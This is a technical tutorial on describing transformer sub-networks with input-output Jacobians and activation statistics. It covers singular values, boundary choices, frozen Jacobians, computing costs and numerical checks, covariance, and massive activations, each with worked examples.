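# Input-output Jacobians and activation statistics as descriptions of sub-networks

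## Sub-networks, Jacobians and what a description should do

Researchers measure input-output Jacobians and activation statistics to describe what a part of a trained neural network computes. A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple steps. Activations are the intermediate numbers, and activation statistics describe how they vary over many inputs. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that shows how much each output of the part changes when any one of its inputs changes slightly.

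Researchers need such measurements because nobody writes the computation inside a network. Developers design a training procedure, which sets the network's weights automatically. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the resulting computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. Jacobians and activation statistics belong mostly to the second step, but they depend on the first, so this section starts with the parts.

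### Networks and their parts

A network is a composition of functions, F(x) = f_L(…f_2(f_1(x))), in which each function's output is the next one's input. A sub-network is a part of the network with a stated input x and a stated output y = f(x), studied as a single function. It can be one layer, ten layers in a row, or a few neurons inside a layer. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) defines a "system" in nearly the same way, as a subgraph of the network with some nodes labelled as inputs and others as outputs. It also gives a degenerate case that shows why the choice of inputs and outputs matters. If the outputs lie upstream of the inputs, every derivative between them is zero, and the part looks inert only because of the labelling.

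The simplest layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result. Each entry is a neuron. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is such a layer followed by a second matrix and constant vector: W_2 σ(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.

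Modern language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its own result back. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each transformer layer contains an attention block and an MLP block, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its effect on the stream h as two additions:

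h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at any depth therefore equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything the blocks have added so far. These equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

The MLP block treats every position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. An attention block runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs. Each head computes an attention pattern, a table of weights A(t, t′) for how much position t takes from position t′, and then adds the sum over t′ of A(t, t′) W_O W_V h(t′) to position t. Elhage and colleagues stress that the pattern determines where the information comes from, separately from the matrix W_O W_V, which determines what the head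 carries over. A head is a linear map when its pattern is held fixed, but the pattern depends on the stream, so the head as a whole is not linear.

These are the architecture's named parts, but they may not be the right parts to study. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may spread over several layers. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) tests whether heads are the right parts in a setting where the correct computation is known. Its transformers learn sequences generated by several independent factors, and they represent those factors in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream. The heads need not divide up the same way, because the task constrains only their total contribution. A head that nobody can interpret may therefore just be a poor choice of sub-network,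 even though its Jacobian is as easy to compute as that of a good choice.

### The Jacobian

Suppose a sub-network takes n numbers and returns m. Its Jacobian at the input x, written J(x), is the matrix with m rows and n columns whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. For a change d in the input,

f(x + d) = f(x) + J(x)d + error,

and the error shrinks faster than d does as d goes to zero.

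Our running example is the function f(x_1, x_2) = (3x_1, 2x_1² + 5x_2). At the input (1, 0), its Jacobian has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). For the input change d = (0.1, 0.1), the Jacobian predicts an output change of (0.3, 0.9), and the actual change is (0.3, 0.92). For d = (1, 1), the prediction is (3, 9) and the actual change is (3, 11). Making the input change ten times larger made the error a hundred times larger, from 0.02 to 2. For real transformer layers, the size of this error has to be measured; *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports around 5% for small perturbations.

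The Jacobian also depends on the input. At (0, 0) the same function has a Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (0, 5), so the entry for the effect of x_1 on the second output is now zero. A sub-network has the same Jacobian at every input only if it is linear, or linear plus a constant.

When one part feeds another, their Jacobians multiply. If y = f(x) and z = g(y), the chain rule gives the Jacobian from x to z as J_g(y) J_f(x), with the later part on the left and each factor taken at the activation that actually arrives there. For a plain stack of layers, *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) writes the Jacobian of each layer as DW, where W holds the weights and D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ at the current input. The Jacobian of the stack is then

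D_L W_L … D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1.

The weights in this product are the same for every input, so only the D matrices change from one input to another. With ReLU the slopes are 0 or 1, so D sets to zero the rows of W for neurons that are off.

A transformer layer adds an update to its input, the residual stream, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix I plus the derivative of that update, as *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) spells out. A layer that adds nothing therefore has the Jacobian I rather than zero. If the updates of two successive layers have derivatives A and B, the chain rule gives (I + B)(I + A) = I + A + B + BA. The four terms correspond to four routes: past both layers, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. Each additional layer doubles the number of routes.

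### Singular values as gains

The Llama and OLMo models in that work have a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so a single layer's Jacobian at a single token has nearly 17 million entries, too many to read one by one. The standard summary is the singular value decomposition, J = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions of length one, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions of length one, and S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. J maps the k-th column of V to the k-th column of U, multiplied by the k-th singular value. Each singular value is therefore the gain from one input direction to one output direction, and these directions are called singular vectors.

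For the matrix J with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the product JᵀJ has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 45 and 5. The singular values of J are the square roots of these eigenvalues, about 6.71 and 2.24. A small input step along (1, 1) produces an output step along (1, 3) that is 6.71 times as long, while a step along (1, −1) produces one along (3, −1) that is 2.24 times as long. The input direction with the largest gain is therefore an equal mixture of both inputs, even though the largest entry of the matrix, 5, multiplies x_2 alone.

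Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Such a rotation changes the entries of a layer's Jacobian but not its singular values, which is another reason to prefer gains to entries.

The largest singular value caps how much the linear map can stretch any change, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) uses it to find which blocks of a transformer amplify perturbations most. The paper also computes the average stretch for a randomly oriented change, which can be much smaller than the maximum if the map strongly stretches only a few directions. Trained models seem to have this property. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) found that a few large singular values dominate the layer Jacobians of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from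 Google, with similar profiles across samples. If the remaining singular values are small, a short list of directions can approximate a matrix with millions of entries.

### Three measurements

A high gain is only a potential. It matters when the inputs actually vary along the direction in question and when something later in the network depends on the result. A description of a sub-network thus draws on three measurements:

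- the activations at its input, which record what varies;
- its Jacobian, which gives what the sub-network passes on;
- the downstream gradient, the derivative of some later quantity with respect to the sub-network's output, which gives what the rest of the network uses. The later quantity may be a logit or the loss, the error score that training reduces.

If the input to a sub-network with Jacobian J changes by a small amount d, the chain rule implies that a later quantity changes by roughly gᵀJd, where g is the gradient of that quantity with respect to the sub-network's output.

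No single factor determines the size of that product. Suppose that, in the worked example, the inputs in the data vary only along (1, −1). The Jacobian still has a gain of 6.71, but the data never vary in the direction where it applies. Or suppose that later layers depend only on the first output, so that g = (1, 0). Then gᵀJ = (3, 0), and the second row of the Jacobian is irrelevant even though its entries are larger. Activations alone are also insufficient, because an input can vary greatly in a direction that the sub-network ignores, and a downstream gradient alone doesn't show which inputs affect the output. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves a related fact about weights. The derivative of the network's output with respect to a weight is the activation the weight multiplies times the derivative of the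 output with respect to the preactivation it feeds into. So if the activations in a layer are linearly dependent over a dataset, then for each neuron in the next layer there is a combination of weights that can change freely without altering any output on that dataset. Linear dependence among the downstream derivatives has a similar effect, at least to second order in the loss. A description based on weights alone would therefore include structure that has no effect.

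The same work identifies another source of such freedom in groups of ReLU neurons that switch on and off for the same inputs. This source comes from the nonlinearity and is separate from the other two, so the three measurements together may still leave something out.

### Four aims for a description

What would count as a good description? Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. That is a sensible definition but a broad one, and people who ask what a sub-network computes may want any of four things:

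1. To predict outputs: given x, state y.
2. To predict the effect of changes: given x and a change d, state how y moves.
3. To name what is represented: state what a direction in x or y stands for, for example that the current word is inside a quotation.
4. To reveal the algorithm: state the steps that lead from x to y.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small transformer that learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic. Anyone who knows the task can predict the outputs of a network that has mastered it, but researchers recognised only in retrospect that this one used Fourier transforms. Naming can also be unreliable. When human annotators looked at the text that most strongly activated given directions in the language model BERT, they arrived at very different meanings depending on which dataset the text came from. Barez and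 colleagues point out that even an experimentally confirmed mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour it produces.

The Jacobian is directly relevant only to the second aim. J(x)d predicts how the output changes when the input x changes by d, and the prediction is accurate when d is small.

For the first aim, the Jacobian is not enough because it describes how outputs change but doesn't determine the outputs themselves. Adding the constant (7, −2) to every output of the example function leaves its Jacobian unchanged everywhere. Knowing the output at one input solves this problem near that input. One known output and the Jacobians at all inputs would determine the function completely, since one could add up the changes along a path, but in practice researchers have Jacobians only at a sample of inputs.

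The third aim needs verbal labels, which the matrix doesn't provide. Its entry of 4 means that the second output rises by four units per unit of x_1, whatever x_1 tracks. The words have to come from another source. For instance, the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) takes them from the model's unembedding matrix.

The derivative at one input does not identify the algorithm. For example, 2x_1², 4x_1 and x_1⁴ all have a derivative of 4 at x_1 = 1, and telling them apart requires measurements at other inputs.

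## Choosing the boundary and computing the Jacobian

Two researchers can correctly measure "the Jacobian of layer 12" in the same model and get different matrices if they cut the layer out at different points, feed the model different text, or hold different parts constant while differentiating. They have to make these choices before computing anything, starting with which part of the network to treat as a sub-network.

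### Which part to study

The easiest choice is a component already defined in the architecture, such as an attention block, a head or an MLP. There is no need to search for its boundary, because the code already computes its input and output vectors. But a single head or neuron may take part in several unrelated computations.

A second option is to group neurons by how they connect. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, looked for groups of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest. Trained networks, mostly image classifiers, typically divided into such groups more cleanly than randomly initialised networks. They often also divided more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights, so that distribution alone doesn't explain the result. To test whether the groups do anything recognisable, Filan measured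 how much the network's performance depends on each group and how consistently the group's neurons respond to the same features of the input. Many of the groups, but not all, passed these tests.

Isolating a group of hidden neurons in an MLP is simple. With W_1, W_2 and the slope matrix D as before, the group's Jacobian is the product of the columns of W_2 that carry the group's output, the block of D that contains its neurons' slopes, and the rows of W_1 that feed it. If every neuron belongs to exactly one group, the groups' Jacobians add up to the Jacobian of the whole MLP.

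Grouping neurons doesn't help if one neuron serves several computations, since each neuron can go into only one group. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by dividing up the weights instead. It treats all the weights as one long vector. A direction in parameter space is then a list of changes, one for each weight, and several directions can involve the same weight.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, find such directions from gradients. For each input, they compare the network's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input, and compute the gradient of the difference between the two with respect to every weight. They then train a set of directions so that a few of them are enough to reconstruct this gradient for any pair of inputs. On a toy network that had learned to compute known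 linear combinations of ten inputs, the method found one direction per input, and the coefficients they read off these directions matched the true ones with an r² of 0.92. On a small language model trained on children's stories, 100 directions for one attention block left a reconstruction error of 40%, although most of the directions looked interpretable.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, work on the weights themselves. The authors, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, call their method adversarial parameter decomposition. It goes roughly as follows:

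1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices UVᵀ, called subcomponents. Each one reads the input along a single direction V and writes along a single direction U. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. Train a second network to estimate, at every token position, how necessary each subcomponent is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A penalty keeps these estimates low.
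3. Weaken the subcomponents by any amount that the estimates allow, and penalise any change in the model's output. An optimiser picks some of these weakenings specifically to do as much damage as possible.

The third step makes the method demanding. Removing two subcomponents that cancel each other has no effect on the output, so to detect them, a test must be able to remove one and keep the other rather than remove everything "unnecessary" at once.

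Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed for, about 10,000 were used, and an average token position needed only 205. When they kept just the subcomponents with non-zero estimates, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. In the worst-case test, the KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) from the original output distribution was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation and 25 after 160 steps, compared with 67 when all the weight matrices are erased. So some of the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents do matter in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but a divergence of 25 is still far from robust. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also considers the requirement only partly satisfied,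 and notes that demonstrations so far stop at around 10⁸ parameters.

Answering a given question may also not require decomposing the whole model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of adversarial test, but trains on batches of chosen target data alongside batches of other data. A single remainder term holds the part of a weight matrix that the subcomponents don't cover.

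In the attention layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, every query and key subcomponent of the decomposition had weight in more than one head. Treating a single head as the sub-network there therefore means measuring parts of several computations.

A single subcomponent maps x to U(Vᵀx), so its Jacobian is UVᵀ at every input, and its only non-zero gain is the length of U times the length of V. A direction that runs through several weight matrices has no single activation vector entering or leaving it, so its Jacobian can't be computed in the same way. We can instead add δ times the direction to the weights and differentiate the network's output with respect to δ at δ = 0, which gives a vector rather than a matrix. Chrisman and colleagues use this vector to list the words whose logits each direction affects most. The rest of this section covers parts with an ordinary input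 and output, whose Jacobian is a matrix.

### Where to cut

**The skip connection.** The output can be either a block's update g(x) or the updated stream x + g(x), which includes the skip connection. If the update's Jacobian is J, the updated stream's Jacobian is I + J, because the derivative of x with respect to itself is the identity matrix I.

Including the skip connection can change which input directions appear to matter. Suppose a block's update has a Jacobian with rows (−1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Its largest gain is 1, along the first input direction. Adding the skip connection changes the rows to (0, 0) and (0, 1.1), so the gain along the first direction becomes zero. Both descriptions are correct, because the update responds strongly to a change along the first direction and cancels that change in the residual stream.

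The opposite problem arises when the update is weak. If the update's gains are all small, every singular value of I + J is close to 1, and the decomposition mostly describes the skip connection. It makes sense to leave the skip connection out when studying what a block computes, and to include it when multiplying Jacobians across layers, because the chain rule uses the full Jacobian from each layer to the next.

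A related mistake is to choose a boundary that information can bypass. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), which uses Jacobians to look for better coordinates for activations, avoids this by rewriting the transformer. At every boundary, it joins the residual stream and the current block's activations into one vector, so all routes from earlier to later layers pass through it.

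**Normalisation.** In a simple case, the rescaling before each block divides x by its length |x|. (The common RMSNorm differs by a fixed factor and learned weights.) If u is the vector x/|x|, the Jacobian of the rescaling is (I − uuᵀ)/|x|. At x = (3, 4) its rows are (0.128, −0.096) and (−0.096, 0.072), and its gains are 0.2 and 0. The gain is 0 in the direction of x because lengthening x doesn't change the rescaled vector.

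A Jacobian that starts before normalisation equals the one that starts after it, multiplied on the right by the normalisation's own Jacobian. It therefore has zero gain in one direction, and its other gains shrink as the stream vector gets longer, so stream vectors of different lengths give different gains even if the block after the normalisation behaves identically. Starting after normalisation avoids this, but the Jacobian then describes the effect of changes to the rescaled vector, which cannot be added to the stream directly.

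Normalisation also clutters the matrix by making every input appear to interact with every output, since every input affects the length and the length affects every output. In the Local Interaction Basis work, Bushnaq and colleagues split normalisation into two steps. The first computes the variance and appends it to the stream as an extra entry, and the second divides by it. They leave that entry alone when they change coordinates, which keeps the all-to-all interaction in one visible place.

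**Token positions.** For a text with T tokens, a layer takes in T vectors and outputs T vectors. The full Jacobian has four indices, because each entry is the derivative of output i at position s with respect to input j at position t. It forms a T × T table whose cells are ordinary Jacobians, one for each pair of positions. *Spike No More* (2023), a paper on unstable training, labels the Jacobians of attention heads by output and input position in this way.

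For an MLP block, the Jacobian is nonzero only in cells where the output position s equals the input position t, so restricting it to one position omits none of the inputs that affect that position's output. Attention in a language model that reads left to right fills every cell where t is no later than s. A 512-token text has 131,328 such cells, and at width 4,096 they contain about 2.2 trillion entries. Restricting an attention head to one position makes the matrix small enough to handle, but discards the information the head brings in from other positions, which is usually the reason for studying the head. Common compromises are to fix the output position, for instance at the last token, or to sum over positions.

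### Which inputs

A Jacobian holds at one input, so any general statement it supports about a sub-network depends on the sample of text used. The sample has to include text on which the behaviour in question occurs. Chat, code and children's stories will put a layer in different states, and the slopes change with them. Position within a text can matter too. In their parameter decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues found subcomponents that were necessary almost exclusively on the first few tokens of a sequence, so a sample that skips those tokens would miss most of what these subcomponents do.

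Jacobians also take much more computation than activations, so researchers usually compute them on fewer inputs. For GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and a width of 768, the Local Interaction Basis study used 50,000 sequences to measure how activations vary, but only 500 sequences, or 512,000 tokens, for the Jacobians. Computing the Jacobians took about 24 hours on an A100 GPU.

There isn't much systematic evidence on how much a small sample affects the results, but *JLence*, a public reimplementation of the Jacobian lens, provides one example. It applied the lens to the internal state of a seven-billion-parameter model that had been asked what it was afraid of. With the same model and question, the score for "unknown" was around 0.4 when the averaged Jacobian came from a small set of texts and around 0.7 when it came from a larger sample of Wikipedia. Repeating a measurement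 on a second, separate sample is an easy way to check whether a result depends on the first one.

### What to hold constant

Many parts of a transformer multiply a signal by a factor that depends on the signal. A frozen Jacobian treats chosen factors as constants, fixed at their values for the current input. This changes the derivative but not the network's output.

The SiLU function (also called Swish), which many language models use in their MLP blocks, shows what this does. It multiplies x by sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid is a smooth switch that rises from 0 to 1. By the product rule, its true slope is

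sigmoid(x) + x · sigmoid(x) · (1 − sigmoid(x)).

Freezing the sigmoid removes the second term and leaves a slope of sigmoid(x). The table compares the two slopes at two inputs and shows what each predicts if x increases by 0.1.

| | x = 1 | x = −1.278 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.731 | −0.278 |
| True slope | 0.928 | 0 |
| Frozen slope | 0.731 | 0.218 |
| Actual change in output | 0.0942 | 0.0011 |
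| Change predicted by true slope | 0.0928 | 0 |
| Change predicted by frozen slope | 0.0731 | 0.0218 |

Multiplying the frozen slope by x gives the exact output, which is 0.731 × 1 = 0.731 at x = 1 and 0.218 × (−1.278) = −0.278 at x = −1.278, after rounding. Multiplying the true slope by x gives 0.928 and 0, which are both wrong. For small changes in x, though, the true slope is more accurate. At x = −1.278, the lowest point of the curve, the frozen slope predicts a change about 19 times too large.

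More generally, if a sub-network computes y = M(x)x, where the matrix M depends on the input, then freezing M gives the Jacobian M(x), and multiplying it by x returns y. The true Jacobian contains extra terms for the way M changes. For ReLU layers the two Jacobians are equal, because the slopes in D are constant except at the point where a neuron switches. M(x)x leaves out constant vectors. To include them, the Local Interaction Basis method appends a 1 to every activation vector and moves the constants into the weight matrix, after which a zero input gives a zero output.

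Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applies this to entire language models under the name "detached Jacobian". He freezes the normalisation factors, the nonlinear part of each MLP activation and the attention patterns. The resulting matrices, multiplied by the input vectors, rebuild the model's output vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. Golden uses their singular vectors to look for concepts related to the predicted word. He notes that the reconstruction holds only at the input where he computed the matrices. In calculus, "locally linear" usually means that the matrix also predicts nearby outputs, but the title doesn't use the term in that sense.

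Frozen Jacobians also aren't unique. Llama-style models use gated neurons, whose output is SiLU(w·x) times (z·x), with two weight vectors w and z. Golden freezes the whole SiLU factor, which leaves the derivative SiLU(w·x) z. Freezing the sigmoid and the factor z·x instead leaves sigmoid(w·x)(z·x) w. Multiplying either derivative by x gives exactly the right output, but under the first the neuron reads the input along z, and under the second it reads along w. (Freezing the sigmoid alone doesn't work, because what remains is a product of two linear functions, and its derivative times x gives twice the output.) Perfect reconstruction is therefore no evidence of having frozen the right factor, and any report of a frozen Jacobian has to list what was held constant.

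The usual choice for attention is to freeze the attention pattern A, so the Jacobian block for output position s and input position t is A(s, t) W_O W_V. *MSign* (2026), a paper on training stability, uses the product rule to write out the full derivative, which adds a second term for how the pattern changes while the content is held fixed. Freezing the pattern drops this term, and with it all information about why the head attends where it does.

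The size of the missing term depends on how concentrated the attention is. *Echo* (2026) instead fixes the keys and values (the vectors that a head computes from the positions it can attend to) and differentiates only with respect to the query, the vector that a position uses to search. This happens to isolate part of the missing term. The Jacobian is VᵀSK/√d_k, where the rows of K and V are the keys and values, d_k is the dimension of a key, and S = diag(α) − ααᵀ for attention weights α. With two positions and equal weights, the entries of S are ±0.25. If the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, they are about ±0.01. A frozen pattern therefore approximates a head fairly well when the head attends almost entirely to one token, but poorly when it spreads its attention over several.

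The true Jacobian is the right choice for predicting the effect of small changes. A frozen Jacobian is for dividing up the output the model actually produced, and can't be used to predict what would happen otherwise.

### Passes, memory and random probes

Standard software computes these derivatives in one of two ways. Forward mode takes a change v in the input and computes the Jacobian-vector product Jv, which is the resulting change in the output. Reverse mode takes a vector of weights u and computes uᵀJ, the gradient of the weighted sum of the outputs with respect to the input. In the worked example, the Jacobian at (1, 0) has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Forward mode with v = (1, 0) returns the first column, (3, 4), and reverse mode with u = (0, 1) returns the second row, (4, 5).

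A full Jacobian with n inputs and m outputs takes n forward-mode passes or m reverse-mode passes. The gradient of a single logit with respect to a 4,096-dimensional stream takes one reverse pass or 4,096 forward passes. For a layer that maps the stream to itself, either mode takes 4,096 passes. For an MLP block, one ordinary evaluation gives the activation slopes D, and the full Jacobian is W_2 D W_1. Sparse autoencoders reduce the computation further because only the few active latents need to be differentiated.

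Often the full matrix isn't necessary. A single product Jv shows how a steering direction v affects later layers, and *JLence* gets the direction that pushes the model towards a given word from a single reverse pass. For some experiments it does need full matrices. It then adds the same vector of zeros to the stream at every position and sums the outputs over positions, so that one reverse pass gives one row of the summed Jacobian for all layers at once. Computing the full matrices this way still took about 90 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 20 minutes for one with 9 billion, on an Apple M3 Max.

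Storage becomes a limit before computing time does. At width 4,096, one Jacobian has 4,096² ≈ 16.8 million entries. At four bytes each, that is about 67 MB, so the Jacobians of 100,000 token positions take up about 6.7 TB. In practice, one computes each Jacobian, adds it to a running summary and deletes it. A running sum of J, or of JᵀJ, needs 67 MB however many positions go into it, but one can't later compare one kind of input with the rest without having kept separate sums from the start. One can also keep the ten largest singular values and their vectors for every position, which takes about 33 GB for the same 100,000 positions.

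Summing over pairs of positions is still slow, but random probes can speed it up. The Local Interaction Basis work uses this method, which physicists call "stochastic sources", to estimate the average of JᵀJ for transformers. Computing this average directly requires a separate gradient for each output position. The method instead multiplies the output at each position by a random sign, +1 or −1, adds the results, and takes a single gradient of the sum.

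The worked example shows why this is valid, if we treat its two outputs as the same feature at two positions. With the signs (1, 1), the gradient is (3, 0) + (4, 5) = (7, 5). With the signs (1, −1), it is (−1, −5). Multiplying each gradient by its own transpose gives a matrix with rows (49, 35) and (35, 25) in the first case, and (1, 5) and (5, 25) in the second. The average of these matrices has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), which is exactly JᵀJ, although neither matrix equals JᵀJ on its own. Averaging works because the unwanted products between positions have opposite signs in the two cases and cancel.

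For texts of length T, this reduces the computation from order T² to order RT, where R is the number of random probes per text. Bushnaq and colleagues used R = 1 throughout. One probe is exact for MLP blocks, because there are no products between positions to cancel. For attention, they found the error small compared with the error from having a limited number of texts. Adding texts reduces the probe error at the same rate as adding probes, so it's always better to use computing time on new texts. They tried random signs across features as well as positions, but the error was large even with as many probes as features, so they went back to computing every feature separately.

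### Checking the numbers

Derivative code can fail without any error message. *JLence* guards against a known fault on Apple hardware that returns a Jacobian of zeros, which could be mistaken for a sub-network that does nothing. The standard check is to compare Jv with a finite difference, computed by running the sub-network at x + εv and x − εv, subtracting the second output from the first, and dividing by 2ε. Stepping in both directions reduces the error. In the worked example, a one-sided step of 0.1 in x_1 gives an estimate of 4.2 for the entry whose true value is 4, while the two-sided estimate is exactly 4.

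The step size ε is hard to choose. If it's too large, the function's curvature distorts the estimate. If it's too small, the two outputs are so close that rounding error dominates their difference. *JLence* found agreement to within 0.5–2.1% across four models, but only after adjusting ε. On Gemma-2-9b, the largest of the four, the error was 0.5% at ε = 0.1, 7% at 0.01 and 33% at 0.001. Larger models have larger activations, so their rounding errors are larger too. The 33% error came from the check, but it would look like a bug in the Jacobian. Trying several step sizes distinguishes the two, since a real bug doesn't go away when ε changes.

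A finite difference tests only the true Jacobian. A correct frozen Jacobian should fail this test wherever the frozen factors would have changed, as with the SiLU slopes at x = −1.278. A frozen Jacobian is checked instead by multiplying it by the input and comparing the result with the output. Golden's errors in that test were around 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers, so a correct matrix can have an error a thousand times larger at lower precision.

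## Activation statistics at the input and gradient statistics at the output

The activations and the downstream gradient take less compute to measure than the Jacobian, because one forward pass gives the activations at every boundary in the network and one backward pass gives the gradient of a chosen quantity at the same boundaries.

### Mean, covariance and principal components

Suppose we record the vector x that enters a sub-network at many token positions. The mean μ is the average of these vectors, and the activation covariance is the matrix

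C = average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ.

The mean input is the part of the sub-network's input that does not depend on the text, but it may not resemble any real input. If the activation along a direction is 10 on half the tokens and −10 on the other half, its mean is 0, a value that never occurs. A Jacobian computed at the mean input could therefore describe the sub-network's behavior at an input it never receives.

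For a unit vector v, vᵀCv is the variance of the activations along v. The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix C show which coordinates vary together. If the sub-network is linear with Jacobian J, its outputs have covariance JCJᵀ. But C captures only linear relationships between pairs of directions. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have equal variance in both coordinates and zero covariance, as do points in a round cloud, so both can have the same C.

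The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, ordered by variance. The first few reconstruct the activations better than any other set of the same number of directions. But principal components are always perpendicular, and the directions in which a network represents quantities need not be. Suppose two independent quantities, each with variance 1, lie along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The principal components then point along (2, 1) and (1, −2), with variances of 1.6 and 0.4, and neither matches either of the original directions.

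### Effective rank, sparsity and heavy tails

How many directions carry most of the variance? A common measure of effective rank is the participation ratio, computed from the eigenvalues λ of C:

participation ratio = (λ_1 + … + λ_n)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_n²).

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. For the variances 1.6 and 0.4 above, it is 4/2.72, or about 1.5. A low ratio means that a few directions account for most of the variance, but the sub-network could still use any of the others. With one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1, the ratio is about 4, although activations vary in 101 directions.

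Sparsity is the share of inputs on which an activation is zero or close to it. A neuron that is active on only a few inputs probably responds to something specific, and a ReLU neuron that is off adds nothing to the Jacobian at that input. However, sparsity depends on the coordinates. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has no zero entries. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the matrices around it to match leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so a lack of sparsity in the stream's raw entries is weak evidence about what it represents.

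A direction has heavy tails if values far from its mean are much more common than in a normal distribution. Heavy tails often indicate a rare but distinct event that adds little to the variance. For example, a direction that has the value 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero elsewhere has a variance of only 0.01, while background noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25. Heavy tails are also hard to measure. A sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of missing this event, and in a larger sample the estimate still depends on a handful of tokens.

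### Very large activations in transformers

Transformer activations have particularly heavy tails. In 2022, researchers described outlier dimensions, whose values are far larger than the rest, and in 2024, researchers studied the most extreme values, called "massive activations". According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the 2024 work found them in a few fixed dimensions, mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as full stops. Their values hardly change from one text to another.

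Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced where massive activations come from. Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, has 64 attention and feed-forward blocks. The fourth block adds extreme values to a few channels (entries of the residual stream), and the 62nd removes them by adding nearly the opposite values. The blocks in between contribute two to three orders of magnitude less to these channels, so the values stay in the stream. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

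The feed-forward block produces massive activations because its output in the affected channels grows with the square of the input's component along a single trigger direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and the early blocks move it towards the trigger direction. The token's meaning hardly matters, since at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues tested.

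A few such tokens can dominate a covariance. Suppose a stream has 4,096 channels, each with a variance of 1, and the first token of every 512-token text has a value of 2,000 in one channel. (The largest activation in the 7B model that Sun and colleagues trained as their baseline was 3,818.) That channel's variance rises to about 7,800, which is 66% of the total, and the participation ratio falls from 4,096 to 2.3. The first principal component mostly reflects whether a token comes first in its text. The channel's mean moves to about 3.9, several of the ordinary tokens' standard deviations away from their own mean. In real models several channels are affected, but they spike together in almost fixed ratios, so they produce one very large component rather than several.

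The simplest remedy is to compute the statistics with and without the first position, and to check for other tokens with unusually long vectors, since delimiters can have the same problem. Moving the boundary to just after the normalisation also helps, because RMSNorm limits every entry to the square root of the width, which is 64 here. This brings the participation ratio in this example back above 4,000.

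One cannot ignore these activations as noise in a model that has already learned to use them. Sun and colleagues argue that normalisation turns every token with such activations into nearly the same vector, which gives attention heads a stable default place to attend, known as an attention sink. But models can work without the extreme values. When Sun and colleagues changed the normalisation and trained again, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92 in one variant, with about the same language-modelling performance and only slightly fewer sinks.

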